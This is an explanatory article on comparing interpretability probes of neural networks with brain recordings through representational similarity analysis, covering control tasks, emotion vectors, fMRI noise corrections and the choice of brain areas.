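# Using representational similarity analysis to check interpretability probes against brain responses

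## What would a brain comparison add to an interpretability probe?

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a neuroscience method for comparing two systems, such as a brain and a computer model, by checking whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in one also evoke similar responses in the other. When a probe finds a category in a network, one proposed check is to use RSA to test whether the network's pattern of similarities among the stimuli matches the pattern in a brain.

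Suppose a probe distinguishes a network's responses to photographs of animals from its responses to photographs of tools with 95% accuracy. Nearly all the animals have fur, and none of the tools do. The network may represent the category "animal", which also includes frogs and eels, or it may only detect fur-like texture. The probe would score about the same on these photographs in either case.

### Probes and control tasks

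A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers at each layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes this process in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each word or piece of a word becomes a vector, and successive blocks of computation update it using the context. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector at a given layer is the network's activation for that input. An image network has the same kind of activations for a photograph.

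A linear probe takes an activation *h* and computes *Ah* + *b*. This gives each category a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant, and the probe predicts the category with the highest score. The experimenter fits *A* and *b* on labelled examples without changing the network, then measures accuracy on held-out examples. With two categories, such as animals and tools, this means looking for a flat boundary between them in the space of activations.

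Held-out accuracy exposes a probe that has merely memorised its training photographs, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's success comes from its own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its success may then be due to that training rather than to the way the activations represent the input. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

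Their remedy is the control task. In their main experiment, the real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "walk" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can succeed on these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

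On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could also memorise nearly all the arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang also saw the larger probe mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it had separately detected a plural-looking ending and a sign that the word was a name, then combined them.

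The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes each word's identity easier for the probe to recover and rely on.

The control task can expose a probe that guesses a word's part of speech from its identity, but not the seemingly similar probe that guesses "animal" from fur. To apply the control to the photographs, the experimenter gives every kind of object (otter, spaniel, chisel) an arbitrary label, "animal" or "tool", and trains the probe again. About half of the furry kinds are now labelled as tools, so fur no longer predicts the label. A linear probe that reads only fur would do well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones, so it would appear highly selective.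 The control can therefore detect memorisation, but not reliance on a surface feature that the activations carry and that correlates with the category. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion in a case like this one.

Other papers question whether the control cleanly measures even the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. It argues that the control is therefore best solved by pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier.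 The method scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that representations cannot help predict random labels, so that all success on them comes from the probe.

Experimenters can also design a control to test for one specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes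 at the relevant layers outperformed this control on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The equivalent for the photographs would be to shuffle the labels among equally furry pictures, which would work only if the collection included some furry tools (a paintbrush, say) and some hairless animals. The researcher would also have to think of testing for fur, when the probe might instead be detecting eyes, rounded outlines or grass in the background. An outside standard is attractive because it might provide evidence against a surface feature that nobody had listed.

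### Three claims about one category

People who say that a network "has" a category may mean any of three things:

- The category is decodable: a probe can read it from the activations for new stimuli.
- The category organises the network's similarities: animals lie closer to other animals than to tools in the space of activations.
- The network uses the category: its output depends on that information, and would change if someone removed it.

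A probe's accuracy is evidence only that information can be decoded from a model's representations. Hewitt and Liang's experiments show what a probe can decode from ELMo, but not whether ELMo uses any of that information.

A probe can decode the same categories from representations that are organised very differently. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, draw ten imaginary arrangements of items, most with two categories, and the categories can be told apart in eight of them. One has two tight clusters, and another has a single cloud that a straight line happens to divide. In a third, the items stand in parallel rows, each with a partner from the other category just across the boundary. A linear probe could classify the items in the parallel rows perfectly, even though an item's nearest neighbour may belong to the other category.

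Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study of colour by Brouwer and Heeger. Colours could be decoded from V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, but the distances between the responses there did not match how similar the colours look to people. In V4, a later visual area, the distances did match.

A linear decoder reveals one projection of the arrangement, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* puts it, whereas the full set of distances captures what any linear projection could reveal, provided that the noise is equal in all directions. RSA uses the full set of distances, so it gives evidence about how the representation is organised, but not about whether the network uses it. Two sets of distances can agree whether or not later parts of the network depend on them. Evidence of use requires an intervention, such as removing part of the network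 and checking what it can no longer do.

### Comparing systems that share no units

Three kinds of brain recording matter here. Functional MRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It covers large parts of the brain, but its signal lags by seconds, and each voxel, a small block that may be about two millimetres a side, pools very many neurons. EEG records voltage from electrodes on the scalp, millisecond by millisecond, but locates its source in the brain only roughly. MEG is its magnetic counterpart. Single-neuron recording counts the electrical spikes of one cell through a fine electrode in the tissue. It is precise in place and time, but it samples few cells and requires surgery, so most of the data come from animals.

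Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare an artificial network with a brain even though no voxel, electrode or neuron corresponds to a particular unit of the network. Within each system, the researcher measures how much the response to each stimulus differs from the response to every other, and enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with the stimuli along both sides. If the network and the brain were shown the same photographs, their tables have the same rows and columns, so the researcher can correlate them directly. For example, a network with 4,000 units and a brain area with 300 voxels agree in that respect if both respond similarly to an otter and a spaniel but very differently to a chisel.

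Representational similarity analysis can also compare brains across species. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) compared responses to 92 pictures of objects in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The monkey data came from 674 single neurons in two animals, and the human data from functional MRI of four people, with 316 voxels in each. Across the 4,186 pairs of pictures, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. In both species the responses fell into animate and inanimate clusters, with faces and bodies as subclusters among the animate. The dissimilarities also correlated within each category, at 0.51 for pairs of animate objects and 0.20 for pairs of inanimate ones. The species agreed least on an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two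 pictures that the human participants called ambiguous.

The idea is older than brain imaging. *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) traces it to mathematical psychology, specifically to 1970 work by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They argued that the mental representation of a square must be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light, though it need not itself be square. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini, turned this into a general method for relating brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another.

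Philosophers had meanwhile argued over the same problem as it arises between two minds. Paul Churchland held that a mental representation is a position in the brain's space of possible activity, so two people represent a dog alike if their brains put it in corresponding positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that no two brains have the same neurons or connections, so it is meaningless to say that positions in them correspond. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, examined the question in artificial networks. According to the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, they found that networks with different input encodings and different numbers of units still divided up their activation spaces in similar ways, and Churchland considered this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

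Fodor and Lepore objected that two people can place dogs at the same position on their scales and still represent them differently. One person might rate dogs "small" on size and "medium" on speed, while another might rate them "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness. The supplement argues that this objection carries over to RSA, and it applies directly to the photographs. With a suitable set of photographs, a network whose main dimensions are fur and outline could arrange them just as a brain area does, but for different reasons than the brain area.

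### Why a brain, and what would follow

The first argument for using a brain as the outside standard is that it has not been trained on the probe's labels. Experimenters use their labels both to train a probe and to score it, and Kriegeskorte points out that any classifier analysis has to fix its categories in advance. In the 92-picture experiment, the monkeys only had to keep their gaze on a point, and the people in the scanner had to judge colour changes in a small cross. Neither task involved sorting the pictures, yet the clusters still appeared in the responses.

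The brain also has areas with known category preferences, such as the fusiform face area. In the human data of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, responses to an animate and an inanimate object were more dissimilar than responses to two animate or two inanimate objects. The difference was 36 percentile points in inferior temporal cortex and at most 7 in early visual cortex. A researcher can therefore predict which area a network ought to resemble if it represents the category.

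The brain responses used as the standard can also reflect fur, though. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, functional MRI suggests that the higher areas along the same visual pathway best reflect the perceived similarity of natural textures, including fur. A match with one of those areas could therefore come from texture.

Asking people which pictures seem alike would be cheaper than recording brain responses. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), similarity judgements by participants who had read only captions of scenes predicted the dissimilarities among brain responses to the scenes themselves. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that, although judgements share the animate–inanimate division with inferior temporal cortex, they give more weight to the division between natural and man-made things. Animals and tools differ in both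 respects, so a network that represented only whether things are man-made would probably match the judgements better than the brain responses.

The whole inference runs like this:

1. A probe separates animals from tools on held-out photographs, and does much better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones.
2. The network's dissimilarity matrix for those photographs, from the activations that the probe reads, correlates with the matrix from a brain area that sets animals apart from tools.
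3. Surface features of the photographs do not account for that correlation.
4. If a network matches such an area and surface features do not explain the match, then the category organises the network's similarities.
5. Therefore the probe reads the category, and not a surface feature that goes along with it.

Even if all the premises above are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the matrix describes the activations as a whole, while the probe reads only one direction in them. A network could group animals together and also carry a separate signal for fur, and the probe could have learned to detect fur. The comparison can only provide evidence about the probe if it includes the score the probe gives each photograph.

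Researchers regularly use the individual parts of this procedure. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) correlates similarities in MEG recordings with similarities among text embeddings, and shuffles the pairing of samples to estimate the correlation expected by chance. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares models with functional MRI responses while accounting for nuisance variables. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) surveys earlier work, including a finding that untrained models already capture some of the similarity structure in brain data and that training improves the match. Part of a match may therefore not come from what a network has learned. No recent machine-learning preprint appears to combine all the steps to validate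 a probe, though a study in the neuroscience literature may have done so.

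## How are a probe and a brain area turned into comparable matrices?

Comparing a probe with a brain area requires two dissimilarity matrices whose rows and columns represent the same items. The brain area's matrix is computed from the responses recorded there. For the probe's matrix, the researcher must first decide whether to use the activations the probe reads, the scores it gives or the weights it has learned, since each produces a different matrix.

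### Layer, readout, direction

RSA normally uses the whole layer. Each stimulus has an activation vector *h*, and the squared Euclidean distance between stimuli *i* and *j* is the sum of the squared differences between their activations over all units, (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)ᵀ(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ). This calculation does not use the probe's weights, so a match with the brain is evidence about the layer only.

To bring the probe in, the researcher can use its readouts instead. If the rows of a matrix *W* hold the weights of one or more probes, the readout is *z* = *Wh*, plus a constant that cancels when one readout is subtracted from another. The squared distance between two stimuli becomes

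(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)ᵀ *W*ᵀ*W* (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ).

This is the layer's distance with *W*ᵀ*W* inserted in the middle, so any difference between two activations that is orthogonal to every row of *W* adds nothing to the distance.

With a single probe, *z* is one number, so all the stimuli lie on a line. Suppose an animal probe gives a dog 2.0, a cat 1.6 and a hammer −1.5. The distance from dog to hammer (3.5) is then the sum of the distances from dog to cat (0.4) and from cat to hammer (3.1). For any three points on a line, the largest distance is the sum of the other two. Distances between patterns of activity in several hundred voxels rarely add up this way, so a single probe can reproduce only part of a brain area's matrix.

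Using several probes gives a richer matrix, but probes whose scores vary more have a larger effect on the distances. If the "animal" probe's scores run from −10 to 10 and an "edible" probe's scores run from −1 to 1, the distances will mostly reflect "animal". Dividing each probe's scores by their standard deviation avoids this.

The remaining option is to compare the probes' directions. Each category has a vector of weights in the space of activations. The dissimilarity between two categories is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The rows of this matrix are categories, so the researcher has to average the brain responses by category too, which loses the differences between individual photographs. The method also needs many categories, because two, such as "animal"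 and "tool", give only one distance, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair of values.

### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a matrix of vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed each story and averaged them from the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Finally, they averaged the results over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions to get that emotion's vector.

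The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues found the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half the variance, and removed those directions from every vector. They think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

These vectors are differences between averages, whereas a trained classifier also adjusts its weights to avoid directions in which stimuli of the same category vary a lot. But Sofroniew and colleagues still use the vectors as probes by projecting new activations onto them.

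The cosines look sensible, with fear close to anxiety, joy close to excitement, and a negative cosine between joy and sadness. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotion words that also appeared in an earlier study of human ratings, positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated the emotion (its valence), and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with how intense they rated it (its arousal).

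Sofroniew and colleagues compared their emotion vectors with human ratings and used no brain data. They did use a form of RSA, but only to compare the model's layers with one another. They call the resemblance to human ratings unsurprising and suspect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, would show something similar. A model can learn from ordinary text that "joy" and "excitement" occur in similar circumstances. To test the vectors against a brain, researchers would have to record people's brain responses to stories about the same emotions and average them by emotion. Using all 171 emotion words would give 14,535 pairs to compare.

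The valence axis also appears in smaller models with openly available weights. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations between the first component and valence of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Valence was strong in Gemma's early layers and collapsed in the later ones, while in Apertus it was absent early and emerged around the middle. A researcher who picked one depth for both models could therefore conclude that one of them lacks the axis. The results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. Arousal's correlation with the second component reached 0.45 when the vectors came from Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 when they came from Apertus's, so that part of the geometry seems to come at least partly from the texts. *Gemma Emotion Vectors* provides another 171 downloadable vectors, extracted from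 Google's gemma-2-27b using 205,200 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a comparison with brain data would not require access to Anthropic's model.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses the model's own ratings of the emotion words as its standard. The first component correlated with the model's valence ratings at 0.89. Fitting an axis to the ratings with several components raised the correlation to 0.97, though some of that gain may come from the extra freedom to fit. Even a perfect correlation with ratings would not show what the axis does. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines how far the supposed valence dimension plays the functional role of valence.

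### A matrix shaped by its labels

A probe trained to distinguish animals from tools places them at opposite ends of its scale, so its readout matrix has small distances within each category and large ones between them. A brain area that responds differently to animals and tools has a matrix with a similar pattern. The two matrices will therefore correlate, perhaps only because both reflect the category labels.

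In an extreme case, the labels determine the matrix completely. This can happen when a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations of 4,000 units for 92 pictures and computes the readouts for the same pictures. Because there are far more weights than pictures, some set of weights will almost always give every animal exactly 1 and every tool exactly −1. With those weights, all distances within a category are 0 and all distances between categories are 2, even if the activations are random.

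The emotion vectors are less exposed to this problem. The labels determined which stories went into each average, but nothing in the procedure required the vector for "nostalgic" to be closer to "fulfilled" than to "outraged".

For readouts, an obvious precaution is to train the probe on one set of photographs and compute the matrix on another, which should also come from a different source. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or simply didn't mention their emotions. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 38.6% and 82.6% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in a large collection of natural documents had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had fitted quirks of the generated dialogues, which the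 held-out ones shared.

Testing on new photographs doesn't remove the category structure, because a good probe also separates new animals from new tools. The researcher can therefore compare pairs within a category, where the labels predict no differences. In the experiment with 92 pictures, the agreement between monkeys and humans held for these pairs. An animal probe's training labels treat an otter, a spaniel and an eel the same. If the probe's scores and the brain area both place the otter closer to the spaniel than to the eel, the labels can't explain the match, but a visual feature such as fur could.

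It also helps to compare the readouts with a matrix built from the category labels alone, where pairs from the same category have a distance of 0 and all other pairs have a distance of 1. If this matrix matches the brain matrix as well as the readouts do, the graded scores have added nothing to the match.

Two further controls change the probe or the network. In one, the researcher retrains the probe many times on shuffled labels and scores how well each resulting matrix matches the brain's. On new photographs, a probe trained this way behaves much like a random direction. If the layer as a whole groups animals together, even a random direction will partly reflect that grouping, so these scores indicate how much of the original match almost any probe of the layer would achieve. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies a similar control to ordinary probe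 accuracy in three models trained on EEG recordings. It counts a feature as encoded only if its probe beats probes trained on shuffled and on random targets by a fixed margin. Of 945 combinations of model, task and feature, 847 passed.

The other control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that they could decode one simple property of the input with at least 98% accuracy from a late layer of an untrained network. A probe for fur might also do well in an untrained image network, because some simple information in the input survives random processing. If the readouts from the untrained network match the brain equally well, the match does not depend on what the trained network learned.

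### Decodable but nearly absent from the distances

A probe can decode a category almost perfectly from a layer even when the category barely affects the layer's distances. Suppose animals and tools differ by 0.1 on one axis of the activation space, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A threshold halfway between them is five standard deviations from each, so a probe would make about three errors in ten million. Suppose the space also has 100 axes unrelated to the category, each with a variance of 1. The average squared difference between two stimuli on each of these axes is 2, so the 100 axes add about 200 to the mean squared distance. The category axis adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared distance between an animal and a tool, which is about 0.005% of the total.

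The squared distances in the example vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 28, and the category changes them by only 0.01, so no correlation with a brain could detect its effect. The readout matrix would show two clear groups. A researcher who used the whole layer would correctly conclude that the category hardly organises the network's similarities, but would be wrong to conclude that the probe had failed to find the category.

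Networks trained by the usual methods can end up in a milder version of this state, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly and read both out in the same way from its last hidden layer. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues.

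The network used the hard feature despite its small share. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy feature stayed the same. This took a smaller push than flipping the answers about the easy feature.

The effect on RSA was severe. Networks that computed two odd-or-even features looked less like one another than like networks that computed only single-input features. In the follow-up, a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

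The gap arises partly because networks learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also build hard features from intermediate steps in several ways, so two networks may compute the same feature through dissimilar patterns.

If fur is simpler for a network to detect than "animal", the layer's matrix may mostly reflect fur even when the probe reads the category. This bias towards simpler features is not universal. In one set of experiments on pictures of single objects, ResNets, a common type of network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, showed a slight bias towards the harder feature. It is safer to measure the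 bias in the network being studied, by checking how much of the variance in its activations each feature explains. This requires photographs in which fur and animals vary independently, because otherwise the same variance counts towards both.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) nevertheless derive a precise connection between geometry and decoding in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start with a list *t* of target values, one per stimulus, such as 1 for animals and −1 for tools. For each of two systems, they find the linear readout that best reproduces *t* subject to a penalty. Each readout gives one score per stimulus. Multiplying the two scores for each stimulus and summing the products gives a measure of how well the readouts agree. This sum equals *t*ᵀ*K*₁*K*₂*t*, where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are tables of the similarities between stimuli in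 the two systems.

This expression applies to one labelling. Harvey and colleagues average it over random labellings, which removes the list *t*. After rescaling, the result is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score closely related to RSA. A high score therefore means that linear readouts from the two systems would agree on average over all possible labellings. "Animals against tools" is one of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to divide 92 pictures into two groups.

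The penalty determines how much a faint category counts. CKA corresponds to penalizing large weights, and a readout needs large weights to amplify a difference of 0.1, so the category axis in the example would barely affect the score. Penalizing the size of the readout's output instead gives another standard measure, based on canonical correlation analysis. If there were more stimuli than axes, that measure would weight the category axis the same as each of the other 100. But it would do the same for any faint axis, including one that carried mostly noise.

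Harvey and colleagues suggest that the version for a single labelling may suit comparisons that test a specific hypothesis, such as checking a probe. The researcher would train one probe on the network and another on the brain area, using the same labels, and compare their scores. Sharing labels again guarantees some agreement, so the comparison would need new stimuli and pairs of stimuli within the same category.

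Two distance matrices can also correlate highly when the arrangements they describe have different overall shapes. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a doughnut and flattened them into a ring. The distance matrices from before and after the flattening correlated at 0.986.

### From a scan to distances

For the brain area, the researcher must turn a noisy recording into one response per stimulus. For single neurons, this can be as simple as counting the spikes in a short window after each picture appears. For EEG and MEG, researchers average the signal over repeated presentations of each picture and can compute a separate matrix for every moment after it appears.

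The functional MRI signal peaks about six seconds after neurons become active, so the responses to successive pictures overlap. To separate them, researchers use each picture's onset time to predict the time course it should produce, then use regression to find the weighted sum of these time courses that best fits each voxel's signal. The weights fitted for a picture, one per voxel, form its response pattern.

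This step can create similarities that don't exist in the brain. If *D* is the table of expected time courses and *ε* is the noise in the scan, the estimated patterns equal the true ones plus (*D*ᵀ*D*)⁻¹*D*ᵀ*ε*. The added term depends on *D*, which depends on the order of the stimuli. When two stimuli often appear close together, their time courses overlap and the noise in their estimates is correlated.

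Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) show in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the analysis itself can create structure in a similarity matrix. They analysed scans of people doing a task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. The similarity matrix for the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, had a clear structure that fitted the task. They then ran the same analysis on random numbers, and the resulting matrix explained on average 84% of the variance among the real matrix's off-diagonal entries. Presenting the stimuli in a random order helps, as does comparing patterns from separate scanning runs. Cai and colleagues consider separate runs only a partial solution, and propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarity structure directly from the scan.

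Voxels also differ in how noisy they are. If two stimuli differ by 4 units in a voxel with a noise level of 4, and by 1 unit in a voxel with a noise level of 0.25, the second difference is more reliable, but the first would dominate the distance. Dividing by the noise turns the two differences into 1 and 4. Since neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, a fuller correction uses the full matrix Σ of noise variances and covariances. The distance between two response patterns *b*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ is then the squared Mahalanobis distance, (*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ). It has the same form as the distance between readouts, except that it weights differences by the reliability of the measurements, through Σ⁻¹, instead of by the probe's weights, through *W*ᵀ*W*.

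The researcher must also decide whether the strength of a response should matter. The correlation distance is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between two patterns across voxels, and it leaves out their average level and overall strength. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of about 3.7. Leaving out the average makes sense if one stimulus excites the whole area more than another, for instance because it is more striking. But correlation distance can mislead when responses are weak. If two stimuli evoke no response, their patterns contain only noise and correlate at about 0, so the distance is about 1, as if the stimuli were quite different.

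For a probe with only one or two readouts, differences or Euclidean distances between scores are the sensible measure of how much two stimuli differ. A single score per stimulus has no pattern to correlate. With two scores, the correlation between stimuli is always 1 or −1, or undefined if either stimulus has two equal scores.

Decoding accuracy can also serve as the distance. *Perceptual similarity of visual patterns predicts the similarity of their dynamic neural activation patterns measured with MEG* (2015) fills its brain matrix with how accurately each pair of stimuli could be distinguished using the recordings, and finds that this matrix corresponds strongly to people's ratings of how similar the stimuli looked. But because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this measure stops distinguishing between pairs once they are all easy to tell apart.

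Finally, noise makes distances too large. If two stimuli evoke identical responses in 300 voxels, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, their true distance is 0 but their expected squared distance is 600. When the noise is the same for all stimuli, it adds the same amount to every squared distance on average, so the order of the expected distances doesn't change. But if the dog appeared 20 times and the hammer only 5, the hammer's response estimate is noisier, and its distances to the other stimuli will be inflated more than the dog's.

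Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher estimates the difference between two stimuli separately in two runs, then multiplies the two estimates voxel by voxel and adds up the products, instead of squaring a single estimate. Suppose the true difference in one voxel is 0, but noise makes it 2 in the first run and −1 in the second. Squaring would give 4 and 1, both positive, while the product is −2. Because the noise in the two runs is independent, such errors cancel out on average. Some distances may be slightly negative, and researchers should keep them, since replacing them with zeros would bring back part of the bias. A network normally produces the same activation for the same photograph every time, so its matrix doesn't need this correction.

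### Two matrices for four stimuli

For the dog, cat, hammer and kettle, each matrix has six distinct distances, because the distance from dog to cat equals the distance from cat to dog and every stimulus is at distance 0 from itself. The probe's column below comes from the readouts given earlier. The brain's column contains invented correlation distances, so 0.30 for dog and cat means their patterns correlate at 0.70. The last column contains the bare labels.

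| Pair | Probe readouts | Brain area (invented) | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| dog–hammer | 3.5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| dog–kettle | 3.0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| cat–hammer | 3.1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| cat–kettle | 2.6 | 0.85 | 1 |
| hammer–kettle | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

The two smallest distances are within categories for both the probe and the brain area, as the labels alone would predict. Any evidence beyond the labels has to come from the order among the within-category pairs and among the mixed pairs. In both columns, dog and cat are closer together than hammer and kettle, and dog and hammer are furthest apart. The columns differ on cat and kettle, which are the closest of the four mixed pairs for the probe but the second most distant for the brain area. A rank correlation combines these similarities and differences into one number, using only the order of the distances in each column.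 Spearman's version replaces each distance with its rank, from smallest to largest, and correlates the two sets of ranks. For the probe and the brain area it comes to 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order.

No single probe could reproduce the brain's order exactly, because a single probe places the stimuli on a line. The dog and the hammer are furthest apart, so they would have to be at the two ends, with the cat next to the dog. The kettle would then lie between the cat and the hammer, which would put it closer to the cat than to the dog, but in the brain's column it is closer to the dog. Two probes could produce this order because they place the stimuli on a plane.

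## What do results for separate brain areas add?

Suppose the animal probe's readout matrix correlates at 0.15 with a matrix built from every voxel in the brain. Some of those voxels lie in areas that respond differently to animals and tools, while others respond to texture. The correlation is therefore equally consistent with the probe reading the animal category and with it reading fur.

Results for separate brain areas let a researcher test a prediction about which areas the probe should match. If the probe reads "animal", its matrix should match the one from inferior temporal cortex, where animate and inanimate objects evoke very different responses. It should not match the one from V1, which responds mainly to simple features such as edges. A match in V1 alone would be evidence against the claim that the probe reads "animal". The researcher has to state the prediction in advance, because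 with hundreds of areas to choose from, it is easy to explain almost any pattern of matches afterward.

In an early example, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016), Cichy, Khosla and colleagues recorded functional MRI and MEG from 15 people who looked at 118 photographs of objects in natural surroundings. They compared the responses with an eight-layer network trained to recognise 683 kinds of object. Their control networks included one with random weights, one trained on photographs with random labels and one trained on images of noise. All of these networks correlated with the MEG recordings, so a positive correlation couldn't distinguish a network that recognised objects from one that had learned nothing.

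The results for separate brain areas distinguish what the network learned from what its architecture provides. In V1, the untrained network matched the brain better than the trained one did. In inferior temporal cortex and part of the parietal lobe, the trained network matched better. But a network that learns to recognise objects also learns textures and outlines, so these results don't show whether the better match comes from object categories or from the surface features that go along with them.

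### Predefined areas and searchlights

Researchers can fix an area's boundaries before the comparison by using an atlas, such as a widely used one that divides each hemisphere into 180 areas, or by running a separate scan, called a localiser, for each participant. A language localiser finds the voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Localisers take extra scanning time, but they account for functional areas that sit in slightly different places in different people.

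A searchlight analysis doesn't require the researcher to define the boundaries of brain areas. The researcher takes a small sphere of voxels, computes a dissimilarity matrix from the responses inside it, correlates that matrix with the model's and assigns the score to the voxel at the centre. Repeating this for every voxel gives a map of scores. Cichy and colleagues made one map for each layer of their network. The early layers matched only areas at the back of the brain, while the later layers also matched areas further forward.

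A searchlight can reveal an unexpected match, but it blurs the boundaries between areas. A sphere with a radius of three voxels contains up to 123 voxels, and a sphere centred just outside an area still includes some of that area's voxels. A compromise is to place overlapping spheres along a chosen path, as *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* does to trace how responses to animals and to large and small objects change across the higher visual areas.

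Whichever method researchers use, they shouldn't use the same data to choose an area and to test it. If none of the 360 areas in the atlas truly matches the probe, and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will still be about 0.06, or three standard errors above zero. Reporting only that area would make a chance result look like a real match.

Choosing voxels by their category preference causes a similar problem. If a researcher picks the voxels that responded more to animals than to tools and builds the matrix from the same responses, animals and tools will partly separate even if the scan contains only noise. Choosing the voxels with a localiser that uses different pictures avoids this.

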